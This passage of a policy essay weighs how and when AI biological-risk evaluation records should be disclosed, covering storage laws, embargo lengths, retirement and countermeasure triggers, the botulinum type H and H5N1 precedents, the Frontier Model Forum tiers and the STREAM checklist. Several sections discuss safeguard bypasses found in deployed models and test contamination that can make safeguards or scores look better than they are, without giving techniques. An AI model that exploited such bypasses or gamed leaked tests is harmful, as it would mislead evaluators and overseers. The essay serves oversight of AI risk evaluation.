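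Under an earlier New York text, developers would have had to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed and five years more, according to the National Law Review. A flat five-year period makes little difference for a model used for nine months, but if people were still using a model after five years, the developer could delete the record while it still mattered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes two further provisions of the Act as first signed, which gave the attorney general and the state's emergency services access to unredacted copies and required a yearly independent audit.

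The duty to store evidence is useful because California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an investigator would want to compare a published claim with the redacted text. But the storage clause does not require anyone to read what the developer has stored. Scoring an evaluation requires a reviewer with a right of access, a deadline for the review, and enough of the original record to check the result, including the model version and transcripts.

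The clause may also cover less than it seems to. California requires large developers to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and results. On a narrow reading, an answer key that was never part of the published document has been omitted rather than redacted, so the developer need not keep it. Anthropic's missing score range for the Claude Opus 4 uplift trial predates the law, but developers could discard similar details under this reading. A clearer rule would list the parts of the evaluation record that a developer must keep, whether or not it planned to publish them.

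### Four periods for a model in use for nine months

The example below assumes that a developer withdraws a model, along with every product built on it, after nine months of use, and that each successor also lasts nine months. The evaluator withholds part of the record and counts the embargo from the model's release. The four embargo lengths are the 90 days used in software, the Forum's 12 months, the five years in the state laws and the 25 years of the classification system.

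| Embargo | Position when it ends | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Six months of use remain | Time to repair a weakness in a hosted model | Three months of outside checking, and all later protection for lasting hazards |
| 12 months | The model has been gone for three months | The model, for its whole life, from attacks that use the withheld details | Any chance for outsiders to correct this model's safeguards |
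| 5 years | Six successors have followed | General-knowledge answers, probably until open models can supply them | Most of the value of correcting the tests and thresholds |
| 25 years | Thirty-three successors have followed | Laboratory detail, for a generation | Nearly everything except the historical record |

Of the four embargoes, only the 90-day one ends early enough to help this model's users, and they would benefit for less than the full six months. OpenAI took 57 days to correct GPT-6 Astra's biology score. If outsiders and the developer needed that long here, the correction would arrive with about four months of use left. That could be valuable if the error had hidden a dangerous ability. But if the withheld content included troubleshooting answers, the evaluator would have published content that stays hazardous long after those four months.

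Publication after 12 months is too late to help with the first model but may still help with its successor. The successor has been in use for three months by then, so if a correction takes another 57 days, the model has about four months of use left. The correction only helps if the developer still uses the same test or threshold. A score that applied only to the first model is by then a historical record. A method of defeating the first model's safeguards is also harmless by then, unless it works on the successor, in which case publication gives attackers a way to defeat the safeguards of a model in current use.

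A five-year embargo is as long as the legal storage period, so if both start on the same day, the developer may delete the unredacted material on the day the public becomes entitled to see it. The storage period therefore needs to run well beyond the embargo. Even then, reviewers would be checking a method that the developer may have replaced several times.

After a 25-year embargo, the findings would be useful mainly to historians. That period might suit a full threat model, but the Fort Detrick files are a reason not to make release automatic even then. All four periods are too long for test settings and grading formulas, which carry no hazard.

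### Predictable dates and their limits

A fixed date is easy to verify because nobody has to prove that a repair works, that the last customer has stopped using a model or that an open-weight rival has caught up. The developer knows how long it has to fix a problem, and outside experts can plan to be available when the findings are released. If the evaluator sets the length of the embargo before running the test, nobody can infer the result from the length.

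An embargo date is hard to manipulate only if someone other than the developer can enforce it. Project Zero's deadline works largely because Project Zero holds the report and can publish it without the vendor's consent. A developer that sets an embargo on its own transcripts can let the date pass without publishing them, and outsiders may have no copy to release and no contract to enforce. An outside evaluator could hold a copy, but the developer would have to agree to the release date in the access agreement, before either side had seen the results.

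Someone who cannot change the length of a fixed embargo can still dispute when it started, or claim that an item belongs in an exempt category. The 50-year exemptions and the patent orders suggest that such workarounds are common wherever the same body both wants the secrecy and decides on it.

More fundamentally, the right length depends on facts the evaluator doesn't have when the embargo begins. The T* formula, for example, requires a forecast of how fast hazard and relevance will fall. If an open model starts answering the withheld questions in month four, the remaining eight months of a 12-month embargo add no protection. If better AI tutoring makes the answers more useful to beginners, month 12 is too early to publish.

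Automatic release is also riskier in biology than in software. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, a patch usually follows soon and reduces the danger. A published laboratory protocol can't be patched, so an evaluator who lets an embargo expire through inattention could do permanent harm. For the few items with a lasting hazard, it makes more sense to require a decision on the expiry date than to publish automatically. The patent figures show how easily such decisions become a formality, so someone other than the holder should have to approve each extension. The evaluator should also publish how many extensions it requested and how many it received, since outsiders know that patent secrecy is renewed almost automatically only because the Patent Office releases its totals.

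## Release when a model is replaced or a countermeasure exists

An evaluator can withhold findings until a particular event instead of a set date, and so doesn't have to forecast how long the danger will last. For AI biological-risk evaluations, the two obvious events are when the model is replaced and when a countermeasure arrives, such as a repaired safeguard, better DNA screening or a medicine. Waiting for the model to be replaced makes sense only if the danger depends on that model, while a countermeasure has to work against the particular danger and reach the people who need it.

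### Four meanings of replacement

"Replaced" can mean at least four things. The developer may have launched a successor, removed the old model from its main product (such as ChatGPT), or ended access through the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build the model into their own software. It can also mean that no usable copy remains anywhere. These events can be months or years apart, and the last may never happen.

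Even when developers label a model's status, it can be unclear which event ends an embargo. In OpenAI's API, an "active" model has no announced retirement, a "deprecated" model works until a scheduled shutdown date, and a "shutdown" model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. A model can therefore have several successors and still be active. OpenAI normally announces the retirement of a generally available model at least six months ahead, so an embargo that ended on "deprecation" would end that long before customers lost access.

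GPT-4o shows how much the wording of a release condition matters. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Only one version, chatgpt-4o-latest, left the API that month, although the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests that all API access ended. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a version from May 2024, and two later versions have until 14 January 2027. "The retirement of GPT-4o" could therefore mean any of four dates spread over 11 months.

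### GPT-5.5 after its successor arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and added it to the API the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). It began releasing the successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users on 9 July. In September, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and two related products, Work and Codex, on 14 October. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* noted that developers could keep using the model through the API.

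The retirement went ahead on the planned day, according to the copy of OpenAI's release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and API access did not change. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reported that on 1 December the model still had no API shutdown date.

| Event | Date for GPT-5.5 | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Successor launches | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
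| Model leaves ChatGPT | 14 October 2026 | 174 |
| API access ends | No date by 1 December 2026; with six months' notice, 1 June 2027 at the earliest | At least 404 |
| No usable copy remains | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI could shut the API version down sooner if safety or legal compliance required it. It could also keep the model running longer, because some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which also hosts OpenAI models, has a separate retirement schedule, according to Private DevOps (2026).

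GPT-5.5 remained available in OpenAI's biology products after it left ChatGPT on 14 October. On 30 October, OpenAI launched a GPT-6 version of Rosalind Research, its product for approved life scientists. According to Releasebot, customers could keep using the GPT-5.5 version, and a second product, Rosalind Discovery, stayed on GPT-5.5. An evaluator who took 14 October as the end of GPT-5.5 would have overlooked the users for whom a biology evaluation matters most.

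### Hazards that outlast the model

A successor may share the old model's weakness because developers have good reason to reuse training data, safety methods and filters. A trick that gets past the safeguards of GPT-5.5 might also work on GPT-5.6. Newer models aren't reliably better protected, as SecureBio found when it tested the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Before publishing a trick, an evaluator can try it on the successor, which should take much less work than the original evaluation.

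Replacing an open-weight model is no reason to release a withheld technique for drawing out its dangerous abilities. Nobody can recall open weights, so the technique will still work on every copy of the original that someone has kept, however many successors the developer launches. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends open models to programmers who are tired of forced changes, because a model on the user's own server "never gets retired".

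Even for a closed model, shutdown means only that the standard API stops accepting requests. It doesn't require the developer to delete the weights, and an outsider could not confirm that the developer had deleted them.

A transcript containing correct advice on a hazardous laboratory problem also remains dangerous after GPT-5.5 is retired, because a reader can follow the advice without the model. Retirement could even increase the risk added by releasing the transcript. While a poorly protected model is publicly available, an attacker may be able to get the same advice by asking it. If the model is withdrawn and its successors refuse to answer, the transcript may be one of the few remaining sources.

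### Too late for the old model

Early outside checking of GPT-5.5 would have been useful because SecureBio had only a week with it before release. When GPT-5.6 Sol arrived, GPT-5.5 had 97 days left in ChatGPT and at least nearly 11 months left in the API, so a correction could still have changed its safeguards. But publishing a safeguard bypass then would have exposed a model that people were still using.

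Waiting for a later event removes that danger but also loses much of the benefit. If the value of checking halves every six months, as the earlier illustration assumed, release at the successor's launch keeps about 75% of the value of immediate release. Waiting until the model leaves ChatGPT keeps about 52%, and waiting for an API shutdown in June 2027 keeps about 22%. After the shutdown, any remaining value comes from improving later tests, because there are no GPT-5.5 safeguards left to correct.

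OpenAI scheduled the older GPT-5 to remain available even longer, for 16 months from its release in August 2025 to its API shutdown on 11 December 2026. Employees had reportedly found problematic answers about biology by autumn 2025. An embargo lasting until the API shutdown would have kept the evidence from outsiders for more than a year after employees found it, and for the whole time customers could use the model.

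### Delaying or relabelling a retirement

The developer decides when to retire its model, so releasing the evaluation record when the model is replaced lets the developer choose when that record becomes public. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. That rule makes commercial sense but is unrelated to biological risk.

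The same need for computing power makes it expensive to keep a popular model in ChatGPT just to withhold some transcripts, but keeping one small deployment running would cost much less. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 but will remain available through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Some workspaces in the United Arab Emirates will also keep the related GPT-5.6 Terra for now. OpenAI may have good reasons for these exceptions, and there is no sign that it made them to keep evaluation records private. But if an embargo lasted until the last customer lost access, one such arrangement could extend it indefinitely.

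A developer can also influence when an embargo ends by choosing what to call its models. If the embargo ends when a successor launches, the developer can call the new model an update. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant replies and kept the name. That was reasonable for a change of style, but nobody has defined how large a change makes a new model. If the embargo ends when the model retires, the developer can keep selling the same weights as a different product, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-Rosalind-6 with the weights of GPT-6 Astra.

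Outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has been replaced by checking whether its name still works. Google planned to send requests for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to a newer model from 1 December 2026, so the old name would still produce answers after the old model was gone. An access agreement could instead refer to the tested weights. The developer would give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the weights file and would have to declare every product that used it. The evaluator would still depend on the developer's honesty, but a false declaration would clearly breach the agreement, whereas the parties could dispute what counts as an "update".

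### The case for waiting until retirement

A replacement trigger does suit content that is dangerous only in combination with one closed model. A prompt wording that defeats only GPT-5.5's safeguards becomes harmless once nobody can send that model a request. A fixed embargo can end too early. One lasting 12 months from GPT-5.5's release would end on 23 April 2027, when the model will probably still be in the API. For GPT-5, a 12-month embargo would have ended four months before the planned API shutdown. Waiting until the model is shut down protects customers for as long as they use it, even if the developer keeps it available longer than expected.

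The evaluation record also becomes less commercially sensitive once the model is replaced. Competitors learn less from the settings and filters of a model two generations old, and the developer has fewer sales to lose if the record is embarrassing. Developers who would refuse an earlier release may therefore agree to one after the model is retired. That may be the best agreement an evaluator can get for a safeguard bypass that the developer never repairs, but waiting that long is hard to justify for test settings, scores and grading formulas, which are nearly harmless.

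### The botulinum toxin called type H

Biologists have publicly made release depend on a countermeasure at least once. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years. They test samples from babies to diagnose botulism and identify the toxin type (WKNO FM, 2013). The patient in this case survived.

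Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and antitoxin is the only drug that shortens the illness. Scientists sort the toxins into types, labelled A to G at the time, by which antitoxin neutralises them. When the California team tested the new toxin in mice, the antitoxins for the seven known types failed, including a US Army product that covers all seven. The team named the toxin type H.

Barash and Arnon described a new botulinum toxin in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the gene sequence. They did not want anyone to make the toxin in a laboratory before an effective antitoxin existed, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. Their concern had a precedent, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to attack Tokyo with botulinum toxin in the 1990s.

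The health reporter Helen Branswell wrote at the time that the journal planned to add the sequence to the scientific record once someone had developed an antitoxin for type H. She mentioned no date for releasing it if no one did.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had been through his own dispute over publishing H5N1 flu research, asked Branswell, "Why rush now?" He thought the team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the discovery was important enough to tell other scientists about. Fouchier had a point, because the papers publicized a toxin with no known antidote. But waiting would also have kept other scientists from testing the claim, which turned out to be necessary.

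The discoverers and the journal decided to withhold the sequence and chose the event that would end the withholding. Government officials had discussed the discovery with the team, but a commentary in the journal went further and stated that a committee from several branches of the US government had "reviewed and approved" the submission of the papers. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* corrected this. Government representatives had neither received nor reviewed the manuscripts, and the government had no authority to approve or block their submission.

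The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had asked California for the bacterial strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014. According to CIDRAP, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin later reported in the same journal that the toxin was less of a threat than the first papers had suggested. Existing antitoxin neutralised it.

### Withholding the sequence and withholding the strain

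Withholding the strain and withholding the sequence had different effects. The CDC had been waiting for the strain since 2011, about two years before the discoverers published without the sequence, so the embargo on the sequence does not alone explain why nobody corrected the claim for years.

Anyone with the sequence and the right skills could have tried to make the toxin, so withholding the sequence from the public reduced a real risk, though nobody can say by how much. It also stopped outside scientists from seeing that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, which would have given them reason to think existing antitoxins might work against it. But someone would still have had to test antitoxins on the toxin itself to settle the question.

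The strain was the obvious source of toxin for such a test. Sending it to the CDC would have added little danger, since the agency already works with botulinum toxins and would not have released anything to the public. The delay therefore held up a good deal of checking and added little safety. The CDC received the strain about three months after the papers came out, so publicity may have hastened the transfer, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

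The answer key to an AI-bio evaluation resembles the sequence, because it could help an attacker directly and copies can't be recalled. Access to the exact model version resembles the strain, because another laboratory needs it to repeat the test. An evaluator can withhold the answer key from the public and still let an approved laboratory test the model. If it withholds both, an error may go uncorrected until the embargo ends.

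### A disagreement about whether the countermeasure existed

Harvard Medical School's *Uncovering Toxin X* later called type H "a false alarm", though other accounts are more qualified. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, agrees that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin but adds that they do so much less efficiently than with the standard toxins, and that the difference depends on the product. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* describes both the original failures, which included tests with large amounts of a research antitoxin, and the later successes with a combination of antitoxins.

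Scientists also disagreed about the name. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016), a study from Wisconsin and the CDC, treated the toxin as a mixture of types F and A. Another group preferred HA, and the full title of *Crystal Structure of the Receptor-Binding Domain of Botulinum Neurotoxin Type HA* includes all three names.

The dispute over the toxin's name affected whether the embargo should end, because a toxin counts as a new type only if the antitoxins for the other types fail to neutralise it. If it was type H, no antitoxin existed and the sequence had to stay private. If it was FA, an antitoxin already existed when the discoverers published, and the reason for the embargo had never applied.

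The journal's wording made this harder to resolve because it referred to the development of a new antitoxin, when the important discovery was that an old one worked. Once scientists knew that, drug makers had less reason to develop one specifically for type H, so the development the journal planned for might never have happened. A better trigger would have been an independent laboratory's report on whether any available antitoxin gave adequate protection. "Adequate" would have needed a definition beforehand, because the existing products were much less efficient.

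An antitoxin that works in a laboratory may be too scarce to protect many people, whereas software makers can send a repair to every user. The Paraphrase Project, which found gaps in DNA-screening software, arranged a fix with suppliers before it published. A developer can repair every copy of an AI model that runs on its own servers, but a repair to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it, which excludes attackers.

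### Conditions for a sound event trigger

Outsiders should be able to observe the event that triggers release, or they won't know that a release is overdue. Whoever is withholding the content should not control the event, and the event should change the hazard of that particular content. The embargo also needs a backstop date.

The table applies the first three of these conditions to possible triggers. Its ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

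| Event | Can outsiders observe it? | Outside the developer's control? | Does it reduce the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor launches | Yes | No | No |
| Model leaves the main product | Yes | No | Slightly, for tricks specific to that model |
| API access ends | Mostly, though private contracts and other hosts may continue | No | Yes for tricks specific to a closed model, no for dangerous answers |
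| No usable copy remains | No | Only for open weights | Yes for model-specific tricks, no for dangerous answers |
| Developer announces a repair | Yes, but not whether it works | No | Only if the repair works |
| Independent evaluator confirms the repair | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the result | Mostly, though the evaluator needs access | Yes, while the repair lasts |
| Open-weight models reliably give the withheld answers | Yes, if someone tests them | Yes, unless the developer also makes the open models | Yes |

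No form of replacement meets all three conditions. Independent confirmation of a repair comes much closer to meeting them, but a repair may not last. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra is a warning that a new version can lose protection its predecessors had, and by then the evaluator may have published the trick. Evaluators could reduce this risk by testing every later model with the trick before release.

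An answer's spread to open-weight models is more permanent. Once anyone can download a model that reliably gives the answer, the developer can't take it back, so the event that triggers the release is as irreversible as the release itself. It is difficult to decide what "reliably" means. The evaluator would have to set a threshold, such as nine correct answers in ten attempts, before testing any open model. It would also have to apply the threshold to each question separately, or easy questions could trigger the release of hard ones.

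For a safeguard bypass found in GPT-5.5, a rule might require the evaluator to publish the details once an independent laboratory has confirmed that the bypass fails on every version the developer still offers, including specialist products that share the same weights. If that hasn't happened by 23 April 2027, a year after the model's release, someone other than the developer would decide whether to extend the embargo, and the evaluator would publish the decision and any new date. The developer could still delay the repair, but doing so would not extend the embargo without an outsider's approval.

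## Releasing evaluation methods and scores without hazardous content

An evaluator can publish the harmless parts of a record immediately. Evaluation methods, meaning how the evaluators built, ran, graded and analysed a test, are mostly harmless, but laboratory methods for handling or changing an organism or a toxin may not be.

An AI biological-risk evaluation is an experiment on a model. To judge it, outsiders mainly need to know which model the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how many questions they asked and which people they compared it with. Withholding laboratory methods therefore hinders them less than it would hinder readers of a biology paper, who need those methods to repeat the experiment. The questions and answer keys are harder to release because they can be part of the evaluation method and also contain laboratory methods.

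### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

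In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. Researchers who monitor wild flu viruses, for example, wanted to know which genetic changes to look for.

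No system existed for sharing the full papers with only selected scientists, and nobody managed to build one in time. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and reconcile the arrangement with export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial versions quickly. In March, the advisory board examined revised manuscripts and changed its advice, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

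The plan failed partly because the laboratory details were what other flu scientists needed most. This is less of a problem for AI biological-risk evaluations, where a reader can learn a lot from the test settings and scores. But the journals also had nobody ready to hold the withheld text, and an evaluator who promises to share details with "trusted experts" could easily have the same problem.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

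The Frontier Model Forum sorts the evaluation record into tiers by audience. The tiers came out of expert discussions and reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information or attention hazard.

| Tier | Who may see it | Contents | Contents that may change tier with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
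| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, participants' background, models tested, example tasks, analysis method, main findings, limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, analysis method, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis, ways of enhancing the model | Threat models, detailed analysis, enhancements |
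| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

Tier 1 lets readers check a good deal about an evaluation. Even when the questions are private, the Forum wants developers to publish the model's accuracy, the human baseline and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. It also recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with anything hazardous removed, and enough about the analysis for readers to assess the results critically. The range of possible scores, which Anthropic did not publish for its Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, seems to belong in Tier 1 too.

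The Forum is more restrictive about uplift trials and would keep their detailed methods within trusted networks or fully private. Outsiders would therefore see the least detail about the most informative kind of evidence. Some of that detail may well be dangerous, but session lengths and the rules for excluding participants are not.

Many of the experts wanted developers to publicly disclose enhancements, such as giving the model extra tools or training it further to bring out its abilities, but too few agreed to put this disclosure in Tier 1. The Forum suggests developers could at least publish the hours they spent or general principles such as the use of tools. Those details would help a reader tell a serious attempt to find a dangerous ability from a quick one.

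### Redactions that reveal the result

Under the Forum's approach, an evaluator may publish less after finding something dangerous, which raises the earlier objection that readers can infer the result from what is left out.

How much readers can infer from a redaction depends on how often the evaluator withholds similar material for other reasons. Suppose one evaluation in ten finds something dangerous, and the evaluator always redacts the transcripts when that happens. If it also redacts them in 5% of harmless cases, a reader who sees a redaction can be 69% confident that the result was dangerous. If it redacts them in half of the harmless cases, the figure drops to 18%. Only if the evaluator always redacts the transcripts does a redaction reveal nothing, leaving the figure at the original 10%.

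Omitting details often tells readers nothing new, because the Forum would still have the developer publish the overall risk level. Once a developer has rated a model High in biology, a missing transcript gives an attacker little extra information. The objection that omissions reveal information is much stronger for a vulnerability. If an evaluator normally names every model it tests but leaves one unnamed, readers may be able to identify it from release dates and then look for the weakness.

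The Forum's advice on naming models is not fully consistent. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help. Elsewhere it advises against identifying a model with an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. When a publicly available model has such a vulnerability, the evaluator has to choose between the two recommendations. The safer choice is to withhold the name until the developer has fixed the vulnerability, and to use the same wording whenever a model is left unnamed, including in harmless cases.

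Some experts wanted more openness when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the evaluator has already checked that the ability is absent and because outsiders need to be able to test the safety claim. The first reason is partly circular. If the evaluator was wrong about the model, it may also have been wrong that the transcripts were harmless, and it cannot take back published transcripts even if it withdraws the claim.

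The second reason is stronger, and an evaluator can act on much of it without publishing transcripts. A finding that a model can't do something is only as reliable as the effort to elicit that ability. The most useful extra details to publish are therefore the tools used, the number of attempts, the hours of expert work and whether the safeguards were off. Most of these details are harmless to publish, whatever the result.

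### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these general aims into a checklist for model reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but not uplift trials or red-teaming.

Three criteria about the threat require the developer to explain which attacker and ability the test relates to, state what scores would count as evidence for or against that ability, and give a sample question with its answer. Nine more cover how the test was built and graded, including the number of questions, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how far the graders agreed.

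The three criteria in the elicitation group cover the exact model version, the active safeguards, and what the evaluators did to bring out the model's full ability. Another three cover the model's scores, their uncertainty, and results under different conditions. Five cover the human baseline or the reason for not having one.

The last five concern the conclusions. A developer has to state its overall judgement and what evidence would have changed it, predict how performance might improve soon, and describe any notable disagreement among the people who interpreted the results. It also has to say how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which helps readers judge how carefully the team could have considered them without revealing anything about biology.

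McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of how to redact a question about a hazardous procedure. They remove the pathogen, the genetic targets and the steps, but keep the structure of the task and the approximate length of each missing passage. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. A reader can see that the model had to write several hundred words of detailed procedure rather than pick one of four options.

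When details are too sensitive to publish even in this form, STREAM lets the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's attestation in the model report. The developer then loses no marks for leaving the details out.

An attestation could report the results of checking a file, since merely confirming that someone received it is of little use. For example, if an institute's experts re-examined 50 randomly chosen answers from a long answer key and found no mistakes, they could state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the answers are wrong. The public would then have evidence of the key's accuracy without seeing the answers, though it would still have to trust the experts.

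STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test. Full reporting still helps, because readers can then see what is wrong with the test.

### Three model reports under the checklist

The STREAM grades given earlier for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reports come from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025. All three graders had helped write the standard. Two of them independently assessed most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment for Gemini. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to challenge the results.

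Some STREAM criteria are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23 in the comparison. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. But no single test met all 16, because each developer disclosed things the others left out. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only the other two developers gave the human baseline. Information hazards probably don't explain these omissions, because neither kind of figure would help an attacker.

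None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Security concerns may explain some of the missing elicitation detail, but the graders would have accepted an attestation in its place.

Google's report didn't include human scores, which made Gemini 2.5 Pro's results harder to interpret. The report showed that the model had beaten earlier Gemini models. When the graders added human scores from other publications, it also beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons was skewed in the model's favor because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

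The o3 report shows how a short note about methods can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Because OpenAI had disclosed its format, a careful reader could have suspected that the scores were equal because the easier version had reached its ceiling, not because o3 hadn't improved. Only someone with access to the questions and both models could confirm this.

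These grades are a poor guide to reporting in late 2026, because all three reports came out before STREAM existed and the graders thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Errors that outsiders can find

The table shows which errors outsiders could find if a developer published its evaluation methods and scores in full but withheld the questions, answers, transcripts and detailed threat model. The ratings are inferences from the STREAM criteria and the cases in this section.

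| Error | Can methods and scores alone reveal it? | What else a reviewer may need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistical test or missing uncertainty | Yes, usually | Individual scores, without the answers |
| Sample too small | Yes | Nothing |
| Faulty grading | Partly: the treatment of refusals, grader agreement | Rubric and transcripts, to find misgraded replies |
| Weak or unequal elicitation | Partly: tools, attempts, active safeguards | Prompts and transcripts, to judge the effort |
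| Unsuitable human baseline | Yes, mostly | The test as participants saw it |
| Wrong answer key | No, though scores may give a hint | Questions and answers |
| Unrealistic threat model | Partly: the type of attacker and the assumed obstacle | The full threat model |

The biggest gap is wrong answer keys, which outsiders can't reliably detect from the scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that strong models have stopped improving well below 100% on several biology benchmarks. Such a plateau can be a sign of wrong answer keys, but it could also mean that the remaining questions are very hard.

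A bad answer key can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong, and a model that knows 85% of the material gets no credit on those questions. It will score about 76.5%. If the threshold for concern is 80%, the model will be wrongly cleared, even though the published methods may look sound. Catching this kind of error is the best use for an attestation, because even full disclosure of the statistics would not reveal it.

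Readers can criticise some parts of a threat model from an outline alone. A developer might assume, for example, that the attacker is a lone novice with a small budget and that laboratory skill is the main obstacle. Readers can object that a small trained group is more plausible without knowing which agent or procedure the developer considered. They would need the full version to find a mistake about whether a particular step is difficult.

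### The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. It recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Graders scored the accuracy of their answers to questions about creating a biological threat on a 10-point scale. The average score was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI judged these differences not statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

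The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized the study within days, in *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome*. He objected mainly to OpenAI's correction for testing many differences at once. Researchers use such corrections because, with enough comparisons, one will eventually look "significant" by luck. Marcus argued that avoiding false alarms was the wrong priority in a safety study, where missing a real danger is worse.

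The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a result needs a p-value below 0.5%. A study that splits 50 experts evenly between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% cut-off. At 0.5%, the effect has to be slightly larger than one standard deviation for the same chance of detection. The study could easily miss a moderate but real benefit at either cut-off.

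Marcus was right that a non-significant result from a study this small is weak evidence of safety. But OpenAI had a legitimate reason to correct for chance findings, and dropping the correction would not have made the study large enough to settle the matter. It would have been better to name one main outcome in advance and recruit enough people to measure it.

The argument depended entirely on sample sizes, average scores and the choice of statistical test, all of which OpenAI could publish safely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* cites the study as an example of how to redact a sample question. But readers could not tell from the published numbers whether the graders had marked the answers correctly. A systematic marking error would have affected Marcus's reading of the data as much as OpenAI's.

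### Tests that stay private after the danger has passed

Some questions will become harmless while evaluators are still using them, but publishing them would still spoil the test for reuse.

Suppose a model could answer half the questions on a test without having seen them, but 30% of the questions leaked into its training data and it memorised the answers. It will score about 65%. The inflated score may lead the developer to restrict the model unnecessarily. A leaked safeguard test can cause the opposite error. If a developer trains the model to refuse those exact requests, even by accident, its safeguards will look stronger than they are against requests worded differently.

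SecureBio checks for leaks by regularly comparing scores on its shared questions with scores on its private holdouts. In the example above, the model would score about 65% on the shared questions and about 50% on the holdouts. That 15-point gap would be hard to explain by chance with 100 holdout questions but could easily be luck with 30, so a small holdout set gives less protection than it seems to.

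SecureBio puts marker text, known as canary strings, in its tests, but the strings can't be used to detect copying if someone takes the questions without them. Developers receive only summary statistics, so they would find it difficult to train on the specific questions their models got wrong.

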